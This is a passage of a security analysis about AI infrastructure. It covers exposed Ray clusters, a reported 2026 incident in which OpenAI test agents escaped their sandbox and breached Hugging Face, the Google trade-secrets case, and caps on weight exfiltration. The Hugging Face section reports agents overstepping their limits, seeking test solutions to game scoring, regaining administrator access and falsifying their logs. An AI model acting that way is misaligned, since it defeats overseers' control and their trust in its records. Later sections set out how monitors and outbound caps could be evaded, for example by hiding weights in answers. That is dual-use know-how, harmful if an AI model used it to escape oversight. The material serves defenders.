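Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or compromised. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The growth is also uncertain, because Lumelsky and Elbaz compare the count with "a few thousand" in 2024 but elsewhere call it a tenfold increase, which would imply a starting point above 20,000. Their individual finds are more informative. One compromised cluster had more than 1,000 machines, and another server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets.

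Anyscale took almost two years to deliver the authentication it had promised. Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, can require a token (a secret string) with every request. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) described the feature as "opt-out", but users had to turn it on. Ray's *Token Authentication* documentation still listed "disabled" as the default in May 2026.

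The default has since begun to change. Version 2.59, which pepy.tech's *ray* page dates to 2 October 2026, turns on authentication for clusters that users start on their own machines. However, if a user starts a head node from the command line without an existing token, Ray gives a warning and leaves the cluster open. From version 2.61, according to Ray's documentation, every cluster will need a token unless its owner opts out. Older clusters will keep their current defaults until somebody upgrades them.

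### Little skill, and a cheap use of the access

Getting in took very little skill. The 2024 attackers used a free public service to learn which machines had run their commands and a freely available script to seek administrator rights. They usually left the names and passwords of their mining accounts readable in their commands. The 2025 group took its method of entry from published examples and used Ray's error messages to correct failed jobs. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote much of the group's code. But the group did put effort into hiding. It named its miners after system services, and one cluster's dashboard showed graphics processors at 0% use while 23.9 gigabytes of their memory were occupied.

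Administrators could have seen through the disguise with little effort. Ray's job history listed the attackers' jobs on the same dashboard that the owners used. On the cluster of more than 1,000 machines, about 60% were running at full load. An administrator who compared the job list with the work that staff had submitted, or asked why so many machines were busy, would have had good reason to investigate. Oligo, which sells continuous monitoring of running programs, recommends it as a defense, but checking the job list weekly might have ended many of these intrusions.

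The attackers' choice of mining reflects their business more than the access they had. Mining pays quickly, works in much the same way on any machine and requires no knowledge of the victim. An attacker who steals a model has to find a buyer to profit from it, and one who alters a model's answers has to know who relies on them and for what. A group that breaks into hundreds of clusters automatically has little reason to study each one, but an intruder interested in one company would have reason to study its cluster.

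Mining is also easier to detect than most other things an intruder could do with a cluster. It occupies processors and keeps connections open to a mining pool, while copying a model leaves the original file unchanged. In 2025, several groups were fighting over the same clusters by shutting down each other's miners, so an owner who deleted one miner could not assume that its operator had been the only intruder. The safer response is to treat every credential the cluster could read as stolen and to check the models as well.

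### Closing the interface and identifying callers

Keeping the control interface off the public internet would have stopped both campaigns at the start, because the attackers found their victims by searching for exposed dashboards. Staff can still reach the dashboard through an encrypted tunnel with a login. Anyscale offers a tool that checks whether a cluster is exposed. The software company Red Hat enforces network isolation and authentication for Ray clusters by default on its AI platform, so protection doesn't depend on each researcher remembering a setting.

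A cluster on a closed network is still open to everything else on that network. In August 2026, CISA added a different Ray flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that a malicious web page could make a developer's browser send commands to a copy of Ray on the developer's computer. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. Requiring a token would also have blocked the attack, because the web page could not have read the token.

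Ray checks the token on requests between the cluster's components as well as those from users, so a compromised machine elsewhere on the network can't pose as part of the cluster without it. But all users and components share the same token, so anyone who obtains it has full access, and administrators can't tell from the token alone who made a request. By default, Ray stores the token in a plain-text file, where malware like that in LiteLLM might find it. On Kubernetes, administrators can instead give individual accounts access to each Ray cluster separately.

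Ray's tokens also never expire. If a credential is valid for only an hour, an intruder who copied it and then lost access to the machine can't use it the next day. The database passwords and cloud keys on the exposed clusters would have been much less useful to intruders if they had expired that quickly. Expiry does little against an intruder who is still on the machine, because a program there can usually collect each new credential just as the legitimate job does.

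### Separating training from serving

A server that answers users only needs to read one finished model, but on a shared Ray cluster it may run beside jobs that read the training data and write to the model registry. Giving the serving and training jobs different account names isn't enough if anyone who can submit a job can run code with the whole cluster's permissions. Training and serving need separate clusters, with separate tokens and cloud accounts.

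| Account | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Approved data and code | Checkpoints |
| Release | Checkpoints and test results | The registry of approved models |
| Serving | The approved model it runs | Logs on a separate server |

With these permissions, an intruder on a serving cluster could still copy the model it runs, read users' queries and change the answers. The intruder could not alter the data for the next model or replace the approved copy, so the owner could restore from that clean copy. An intruder on the training cluster could damage a future model but could not deliver it to users without getting past the release step. The separation reduces efficiency somewhat, because a laboratory can't use idle serving machines for training without first wiping them and giving them new credentials.

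### Checking that the approved model is the one running

A laboratory can confirm that a server is running the approved model by hashing the weights as the server loads them and comparing the result with the hash in the signed release. A model with 70 billion two-byte parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so at an assumed reading speed of 2 gigabytes a second, the check takes 70 seconds, short enough to repeat at every start. Many servers compress the weights before using them, so the laboratory has to approve and hash the compressed version too.

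An intruder with administrator rights can make the server report the correct hash whatever it has loaded. A separate machine should therefore read the stored file and calculate the hash, using credentials that the serving cluster doesn't hold. This will catch a replaced file, but not weights that the intruder changed in memory after loading. Restarting the server from a fresh system image and the approved copy of the model removes such changes, but an intruder who gets back in can make them again.

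Neither check covers a program that sits between the model and its users and rewrites what passes through. To look for one, the laboratory can send the same prompts to the public service and to an isolated copy of the approved model, with random sampling turned off, and compare the answers. Small differences are normal because of rounding. If an intruder alters 1% of answers at random, 300 test prompts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one altered answer. The test would miss an intruder who alters answers for only one customer, unless the laboratory also sent its prompts through that customer's route and the intruder couldn't tell them from real traffic.

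## Hugging Face, July 2026: a staged intrusion completed in days

The Ray attackers seem to have used months of access mostly to mine cryptocurrency. In one weekend in July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got much further at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The agents, which nobody had told to attack Hugging Face, went from a first stolen secret to the company's private source code in 44 hours.

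OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents left their isolated test environment through previously unknown flaws in a software service that OpenAI ran for them. Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents then looked for the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, thought the main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. On either account the agents weren't trying to cause damage, so the harm they did doesn't show how much their access would have allowed.

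Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The investigators did not try to confirm OpenAI's account, so the detailed times below rely on that account.

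### From an uploaded dataset to the source code

OpenAI published those times (in UTC) in a technical report in August.

| Time | What the agents did | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 08:30 | Ran code in a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left without a login | A base outside OpenAI |
| Friday 10 July, 09:41 | Shared 14 working Hugging Face user credentials, found in a public dataset | Preparation |
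| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | Made a Hugging Face server disclose secrets by giving it a malicious dataset | First access |
| Saturday, 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face server | Foothold |
| Saturday, 19:32 to 20:18 | Found keys to the source code and the company's private network | Wider privileges |
| Sunday 12 July, before about 05:00 | Gained administrative access across several clusters | Lateral movement |
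| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Downloaded private source code | Exfiltration |

The stages match those of the invented laboratory case fairly closely, but the intruder in that case took 61 days to reach the objective. The SolarWinds intruders had access for about 13 months before they released their backdoor.

The agents got in through a routine part of Hugging Face's machine learning pipeline, the servers that process datasets uploaded by outsiders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in that processing to run code. The agents then controlled the compromised servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, where the servers collected commands and left results. Blocking connections to unfamiliar outside addresses would probably not have stopped this, because the servers had legitimate reasons to contact the company's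 site.

OpenAI counts 41 compromised servers and four stolen code repositories. It says the agents also took credentials for databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging, the private network and dozens of outside services. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets, according to Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. OpenAI also lists a private 731-megabyte file from CyberGym, another security benchmark. It is unclear whether this file is among the five.

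Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. This matters because other developers build on what it hosts. OpenAI reports that the agents used a stolen key to change a private code repository and start its automated build, though nobody merged the change into the product. Within two and a half days, the agents had come close to the kind of access that the SolarWinds intruders used.

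Strangers could also access some of the stolen material. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, reports that an outside monitoring service found two public repositories where the agents had stored their tools and stolen files. The service listed 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. Anyone else who saw the repositories might have copied the stolen credentials, so they were unsafe to keep even after the intruder was found to be a runaway test.

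### Alarms that people heard too late or misread

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security records. The company says this system flagged the compromise by connecting several signals. But the system then failed to alert the on-call team, according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that its staff responded on Monday at the earliest, at least 32 hours after the agents' first command. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

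OpenAI had received warnings well before that weekend. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the internal software service, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service by 6 July, and testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access through another flaw.

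Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. OpenAI's staff had read the June alert, and the first theft from Hugging Face came two weeks after it, so the speed of the later attack doesn't explain this failure.

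### Using a model to read the logs

Hugging Face had to make sense of about 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters, running from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's reconstruction quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* peaked at 7,677 on Saturday, an average of about one action every 11 seconds.

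Hugging Face ran analysis agents over the log to build a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download), on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

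Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one. An AI laboratory has the hardware to run one, but if the intruder is in the training cluster, the analysis has to run somewhere else. People also need to check the results. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only a few days, so they likewise delegated much of their reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

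Hugging Face recovered many of the actions from the agents' own logs in the Modal customer's environment and matched them with its platform's records. This was partly luck, because a careful intruder would have deleted or encrypted those logs. OpenAI's agents did experiment with falsifying their records. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where the record showed a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different copies of the records, but investigators would want a copy that the agents could not reach before relying on either.

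### How OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual account activity in its research network. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used.

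On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke those credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights this exchange as how OpenAI discovered its role. Hugging Face also reported finding one of OpenAI's server names and the same storage account in its own investigation. The companies' combined evidence was enough to link the two incidents, a week after the last recorded action at Hugging Face.

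This method of attribution worked only because the intruder's operator wanted to help. A criminal group would not have called to ask for the credentials it stole to be revoked. Without OpenAI's records, Hugging Face might have known the intruder's route and the damage for months without knowing who was responsible.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages and started to rebuild its compromised cluster. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and moved that model's checkpoints to restricted storage.

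Rebuilding had not been enough earlier in the month. OpenAI says the agents that started a new message board on 8 July had been trained while the first board existed. The rebuilt service contained none of the old messages, but the model had probably learned to look for such a channel. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found a signing key that the earlier agents had stolen and left in storage. They used it to make themselves administrators again without breaking in.

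### When the next day is too late

One person working step by step would have needed much longer. Assuming two minutes for each of the 17,600 actions, the work would take 73 eight-hour days. Assuming two minutes for each of the 6,280 clusters instead, it would take 26. A skilled attacker would probably need even less time, because they would skip many of the agents' dead ends, and a team could divide the work. But a human group would still have had to work unusually fast to finish over a weekend.

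The agents saved time by sharing what they found. The stolen credentials were on the message board within 26 minutes of the first disclosure on Saturday, and hundreds of other agents could use them. By then, shutting down the agent that found a password would have done little to contain the intrusion.

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first command on one server to administrative access across several clusters. If somebody checks the alerts once a day, at a time unrelated to the attack, the check has about a 54% chance of falling within those 13 hours. For a weekly check, the chance is 8%. A three-month intrusion would span about 90 daily checks, so missing several would matter much less.

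The weekend made things worse. A member of staff who opened the alert at 09:00 on Monday would have seen it 41 hours after the first command and eight hours after the agents copied the source code. That would have been too late to prevent the theft, but the company could still have started a recovery effort and revoked the credentials before the intruder did more with them.

Even a same-day response can be too slow. On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert at 12:03 and began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Between those times, the agents read 956 secrets from the company's central store, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

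OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On Saturday, the agents found the key to the source code more than three hours after their first command, so an hour's delay would still have left time to interrupt them first. It would not have prevented the first theft of credentials, which needed no command.

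OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its searches for this behaviour after it knew what to look for, and the claim would be more useful if it included how many false alarms the system raises in an ordinary week. Also, only whoever runs the model can use this method. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but had no access to their reasoning.

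A faster option is to let software cut off access without waiting for a person. A false alarm could then stop legitimate work, perhaps across a whole training cluster, but decoy credentials reduce that risk. A defender leaves a fake key where an intruder would find it, and since no legitimate program uses the key, any attempt to use it is good evidence of an intrusion. The agents collected and tested many kinds of credentials, so a decoy might well have caught them. OpenAI has since added deception-based tripwires to its own network.

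### Defences that work at any speed

Some defences work even if nobody notices the intruder in time. Hugging Face processed untrusted datasets on servers from which an intruder could reach valuable credentials and the cluster's controls. If those servers had held no useful credentials and had only been able to return a processed dataset, the agents could have controlled them for months without getting much further.

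The agents' failed attempts offer some evidence that narrow permissions help. One agent obtained a server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server, but the system automatically refused its requests for the wider cluster's secrets. Other agents got further by finding a credential for the company's access management tool, which listed about 54 destinations.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the novelty was the intruder's speed and autonomy, and that isolation, minimal permissions and short-lived credentials remain the right response. The first two fit this case well, but short-lived credentials are less convincing because a key that expires after an hour is still useful to an agent that shares it in minutes. Caps on outbound data also work at any hour, though they would protect a large file of weights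 better than they would a password of a few dozen characters.

Isolation still has to withstand far more attempts than before. Suppose each route into a system has an independent 0.1% chance of working. A person who tries 20 routes a day has a 2% chance of success that day, while a group of agents that tries 2,000 has an 86% chance. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) makes a similar point in a passage quoted by Willison (2026): attackers can now test more paths and replace failed ones faster, so ordinary weaknesses do defenders more harm.

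OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security objective, arguing that agents would then have to defeat all of them simultaneously. That argument seems too optimistic, because in July the agents mostly got past one control before starting on the next. Each additional control still helps by giving the agents another chance to fail and the defenders more time to respond.

### Why a slower intruder might have done better

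There is a good argument that this case provides little evidence about the intruders a laboratory should fear most. The agents crashed a service, uploaded stolen files to public repositories and generated thousands of actions a day. If each action had even a 0.1% chance of being noticed, 17,600 of them would almost certainly have triggered an alert. A patient group that needed only 200 actions would have had an 82% chance of triggering none. These figures again assume that each action's chance of detection is independent of the others, which favours the defender, but the difference in volume is so large that the comparison would probably hold under a less generous assumption.

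Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents within days, whereas the far more cautious SolarWinds intruders went undiscovered for about 23 months. A monitoring system that detects an agent acting every 11 seconds might miss a person who uses one stolen account twice a week. To avoid this, it would need to link steps that are far apart, as graph-based detection tries to do.

Hugging Face noticed the agents but may not have stopped them. Wijk and colleagues report that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July and that the attack wound down afterwards, but they could not determine why the runs ended. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* says the intruder rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. If the runs had continued, Hugging Face might have needed much longer to remove the intruder.

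Automated attackers don't have to be noisy either. OpenAI's agents were trying to finish a test, and their runs could end at any time, so they had little reason to wait. Someone who deliberately attacked with similar agents could let them search quickly on systems the victim can't see, then limit them to a few actions a week once they were inside. The victim wouldn't see the flood of alerts that Hugging Face had, or the mistakes that a human team might make over several months.

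## Slow theft: the Google trade-secrets case and limits on outbound data

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole confidential files by occasionally uploading them to a personal account for almost a year from May 2022. Google didn't discover the uploads until December 2023. Like the ByteDance intern, he didn't need to break in, because his job gave him access. He took designs and software documents for Google's AI data centres, and prosecutors did not accuse him of taking any model's weights. His case is good evidence of how long an insider can keep copying documents, but stealing a model slowly is a different problem because a model is much larger.

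### A thousand files in a year

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on its data-centre software, including software that helps graphics processors (GPUs) handle machine learning efficiently. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets in these files into seven categories. Three covered the TPU, an AI chip that Google designs, and ranged from the chip's internal specifications to the software that manages large groups of TPUs. Two covered Google's GPU machines and their software, and two covered a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. A competitor with these files would have learned a lot about building a training cluster but would not have had a trained model to run on it.

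The amount of allegedly stolen material grew as the case went on. In March 2024, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* cited more than 500 files and announced four charges. At trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. Ding later founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors he could reproduce and adapt Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. He did not tell Google about either company.

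### Why Google missed the copying

To guard against this kind of theft, Google had a data loss prevention system that monitored and logged transfers out of its network. It also logged employees' uploads to storage services, compared where employees logged in with where they had scanned their badges, and limited the most sensitive documents to staff whose work involved them. Ding's work involved those documents, so the limit didn't stop him.

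He copied text from the original files into a note-taking program on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those. In 2024 the Department of Justice alleged that this evaded the data loss prevention system. The later indictment claims only that it helped him avoid "immediate detection", and neither document explains how. These systems often recognise a protected file by its label or hash, and a new PDF of the same text has no label and a different hash. The destination may also have helped, because he was uploading to Google's own cloud service, which many of his colleagues presumably used every day.

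The amount of data would not have looked suspicious either. Even at a megabyte per file, a high estimate for text, 1,000 files over 346 days average 33 bytes a second. An alarm sensitive enough to detect that rate would have gone off constantly.

### Three weeks in December

On 2 December 2023, during a trip to China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google detected it. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy, and he didn't mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December. The Department of Justice reports that he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which must have been after he signed the statement.

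Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the earliest of which was by then 587 days old. Video from the entrance to his building also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when Ding was in China.

By 8 December, Google's logs apparently already contained evidence of his earlier uploads. If the investigators had searched his full history that day, they would probably have found the uploads before he downloaded the files. They could still find them on 29 December because Google had kept logs from more than a year and a half earlier.

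### The verdict and the sentence

A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that his lawyers had argued that the documents didn't legally count as trade secrets and that being a bad employee is not a crime. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit him or order a new trial but put off deciding whether he had meant to benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

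In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stood because, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out, that crime requires no link to a foreign state.

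On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts it at $25,000.

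Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

The judge's two descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. In the August ruling he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort" (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The August description should worry defenders more, because it would mean that a disorganised thief went undiscovered for 587 days at a company with good logs and a large security team.

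### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

Suppose a model's weights take up *W* bytes, a thief can compress them by a factor of *c*, and *r* bytes a second can leave the network without anyone noticing. The theft then takes

*t* = *W* / (*c* · *r*)

seconds. A terabyte (a trillion bytes) holds 500 billion weights at two bytes each. At 33 bytes a second, sending it without compression would take about 950 years. But a thief who can stay for 180 days needs only about 64 kilobytes a second, which is less than most video calls use.

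A busy model service sends out far more data than this. At a million tokens a second and 4 bytes per token, it normally sends 4 megabytes a second, or a terabyte in about three days. The thief's traffic would add 1.6% to the normal output.

Monitoring could in principle reveal such a small increase. Suppose the service's average output varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 200 kilobytes a second. An extra 64 kilobytes a second would be undetectable on any one day. Over 87 days, the random variation in the average shrinks to about 21 kilobytes a second. The increase would be three times that, so the theft could be detected with about half the weights still inside the network. This works only if the service's normal output stays the same. Growth of 2% a week would hide the theft almost at once. A better check is to compare the number of bytes that left the network with the total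 size of the answers the service recorded sending, because growth raises both.

A fixed cap on outbound data works even if all the monitoring fails. If the defender assumes a dwell time of *D* seconds, the cap has to be below *W* / (*c* · *D*) to keep the thief from finishing. The table gives the limits for a terabyte of weights.

| Assumed dwell time | Comparable case | Cap without compression | Cap with fourfold compression |
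|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Hugging Face | 3.9 megabytes a second | 960 kilobytes a second |
| 100 days | The invented laboratory | 116 kilobytes a second | 29 kilobytes a second |
| 180 days | None | 64 kilobytes a second | 16 kilobytes a second |
| 587 days | Google | 20 kilobytes a second | 5 kilobytes a second |
| 700 days | SolarWinds | 17 kilobytes a second | 4 kilobytes a second |

If a laboratory sets its outbound data limit by assuming a dwell time of 180 days, an intruder as patient as those at SolarWinds could take enough data to copy the weights almost four times over. Assuming a longer dwell time is safer but leaves less room for legitimate traffic.

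The cap can be useful even if it only delays a theft. A thief who needs two years to copy a model gets a two-year-old model, which may be worth little to a company trying to catch up with its competitors. The delay matters less if the thief wants help with weapons or break-ins, because an old model can still provide it.

### Anthropic's limits and the SL5 cap

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data in May 2025, when it adopted stricter security for its model Claude Opus 4. It called the limits preliminary and explained that the size of the model's weights helps defenders, because moving so much data should create unusual traffic that security systems can block. It expected to tighten the limits until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even for a thief who had compromised much of the company's network. Anthropic didn't publish the limits, so outsiders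 can't calculate how long a theft would take.

The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, would enforce the cap with a physical device that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Weight enclaves are isolated network segments that hold a laboratory's most sensitive weights and are the only places where anyone can use them. An intruder with administrator rights can usually change a limit that exists only in software, and OpenAI's agents obtained such rights repeatedly in July 2026. The draft also calls for monitoring and bandwidth accounting, but treats the hardware cap as the protection that remains if those fail.

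Thiergart and colleagues state openly that the proposal assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave. Otherwise, the laboratory needs other controls. The assumption fails for a service that sends a million tokens a second from one enclave, because any cap high enough to let its answers through would also let a terabyte out in three days.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a laboratory whose models do research inside the company. If those models send out 10,000 tokens a second, or about 40 kilobytes, a thief who replaced all of that output with stolen data would still need 289 days. The laboratory could reduce the output further by removing the models' intermediate reasoning, combining results before they leave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment that less capable models carry out. The draft leaves the specific limits as an open question.

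A public service could try to get the same protection by dividing its traffic among a hundred enclaves, each with its own copy of the weights. A thief inside one enclave would again need 289 days to copy them. But all the enclaves would probably run the same software, and a thief who compromised it could take a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in about three days. Dividing the traffic helps only to the extent that breaking into one enclave doesn't make it easier to break into the others.

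### Compression and hidden data

The whole calculation depends on *c*, and its value is uncertain. Developers often reduce weights from 16 bits each to 4 so that a model costs less to run, usually with little loss of quality. That alone shortens the 180-day theft to 45 days. A thief can compress the weights further, because the thief has to unpack them only once and can use a method too slow for everyday use. Further training might also repair the damage from heavy compression. The compression companies use in their products is therefore probably a low estimate of what a thief could achieve.

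The laboratory can respond by lowering the cap in the same proportion. For tenfold compression and a stay of 180 days, the cap is 6.4 kilobytes, or about 1,600 tokens, a second. A few dozen researchers could probably work with that, but a laboratory with thousands of AI agents sending results out of the enclave would struggle. Nobody knows the best possible compression, so the laboratory also has to lower the cap further as a safety margin.

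An intruder might get around a limit on outbound data by distilling the model into a much smaller one inside the enclave and stealing that. The draft standard would allow only approved, signed code to run there, so the intruder would first have to get past that control. The training would also tie up processors, which somebody should notice, and the smaller model would be weaker than the original.

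Another objection is that an intruder who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. A hard cap still limits this theft because it counts every byte regardless of content, but hidden data is a serious problem for a large public service that can't use a tight cap. If 1% of the output carries stolen data, a service that sends 4 megabytes a second leaks a terabyte in 289 days.

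The thief still has to collect the answers that carry the stolen data. If that data takes up 1% of the output, at 4 bytes per token, a terabyte is spread over 25 trillion tokens. Buying those tokens as a customer, at an assumed price of $10 per million, would cost $250 million, or about $62 million with fourfold compression. A thief who could intercept other customers' answers in transit would pay much less.

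Thiergart and colleagues recommend monitoring for data hidden this way. One method is to compare a sample of answers with those of an isolated copy of the model, the same check that could expose altered answers on a Ray cluster. An intruder could still hide a little data in the differences that rounding causes, so the comparison would reduce *r*, probably by a lot, but not to zero.

### Drives and distant data centres

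A limit on network traffic does not stop people from carrying data out of a building, and a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Laboratories need searches, locked equipment and rules against anyone working alone with the weights. The draft standard covers these measures separately. Encrypting the weights wherever they are stored also helps, because a stolen drive is useless without the key.

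The cap makes this problem somewhat worse. Any transfer above the limit has to leave an enclave on an encrypted drive, so staff will sometimes carry weights out for legitimate reasons. A thief could try to take one of those drives or add an extra one to a shipment. The laboratory would need to account for every drive from the time staff write to it until they wipe it, and to send the keys by a different route.

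The burden is greatest for training across several sites, because each enclave has to be in one building and enclaves may not connect to one another directly over a network. In ordinary parallel training, the machines combine their proposed changes to the weights (the gradients) for every update. A terabyte of weights has about a terabyte of gradients, which would take 180 days to send once over a connection limited to 64 kilobytes a second. A courier who carried drives between the sites every day would be far faster, but would allow only one exchange a day, while a run that makes an update every ten seconds normally needs 8,640.

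Thiergart and colleagues concede that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule. They speculate that reinforcement learning could work with one exchange a day by physical delivery. Reinforcement learning is a reasonable candidate because the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which each site can do separately. But the attempts would increasingly come from an outdated copy of the model, and nobody knows how much this would slow progress at the largest scale.

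They also leave open whether encrypted long-distance connections could withstand a state's intelligence service. If so, the rule about drives might be unnecessary. Until somebody settles this, a laboratory that wants the cap has to fit its largest training runs into one building or accept a large delay, and a company racing its competitors will be reluctant to do either.

### Why the cap can't protect ideas

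Ding's files would have passed through almost any cap on outbound data. Two thousand pages of 3,000 characters each come to 6 megabytes, which take about a minute and a half to send at 64 kilobytes a second. The most valuable ideas in AI research can be even smaller. A change that makes training much more efficient might be a few lines of code, which an employee can remember without copying anything.

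*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines such insights as techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Weights are a file that a laboratory can lock in one place, but an insight usually exists in many places, including source code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads. Somebody can pass it on in a short conversation or by letting another person see a screen. The report lists 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories, and concludes that technical security alone is not enough.

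Its main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means sharing each insight only with the people who need it and keeping the complete version in as few places as possible. If each person who knows an idea has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, reducing the number who know it from 500 to 20 lowers the chance of at least one leak that year from 39% to 2%. However, the other 480 people can no longer use the idea or notice what is wrong with it.

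Google already restricted access by job, and Ding's job still gave him access to the files he took. The indictment describes him as developing software for GPUs, yet three of the seven categories of material he took concerned TPUs. Narrower compartments might have kept the TPU designs from him, although his work on the wider software platform may have required some of those designs. Narrower compartments would not have protected the GPU documents, which were closest to his own work.

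Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of protection, matched to increasingly capable attackers. The lowest two mostly extend ordinary corporate security. The third adds formal classification, separate network segments and measures against insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, some of which would need government support and years of preparation. Under this framework, each laboratory decides which insights justify these measures. This is hard to decide early, because researchers often learn how valuable an idea is only after many of them have tried it.

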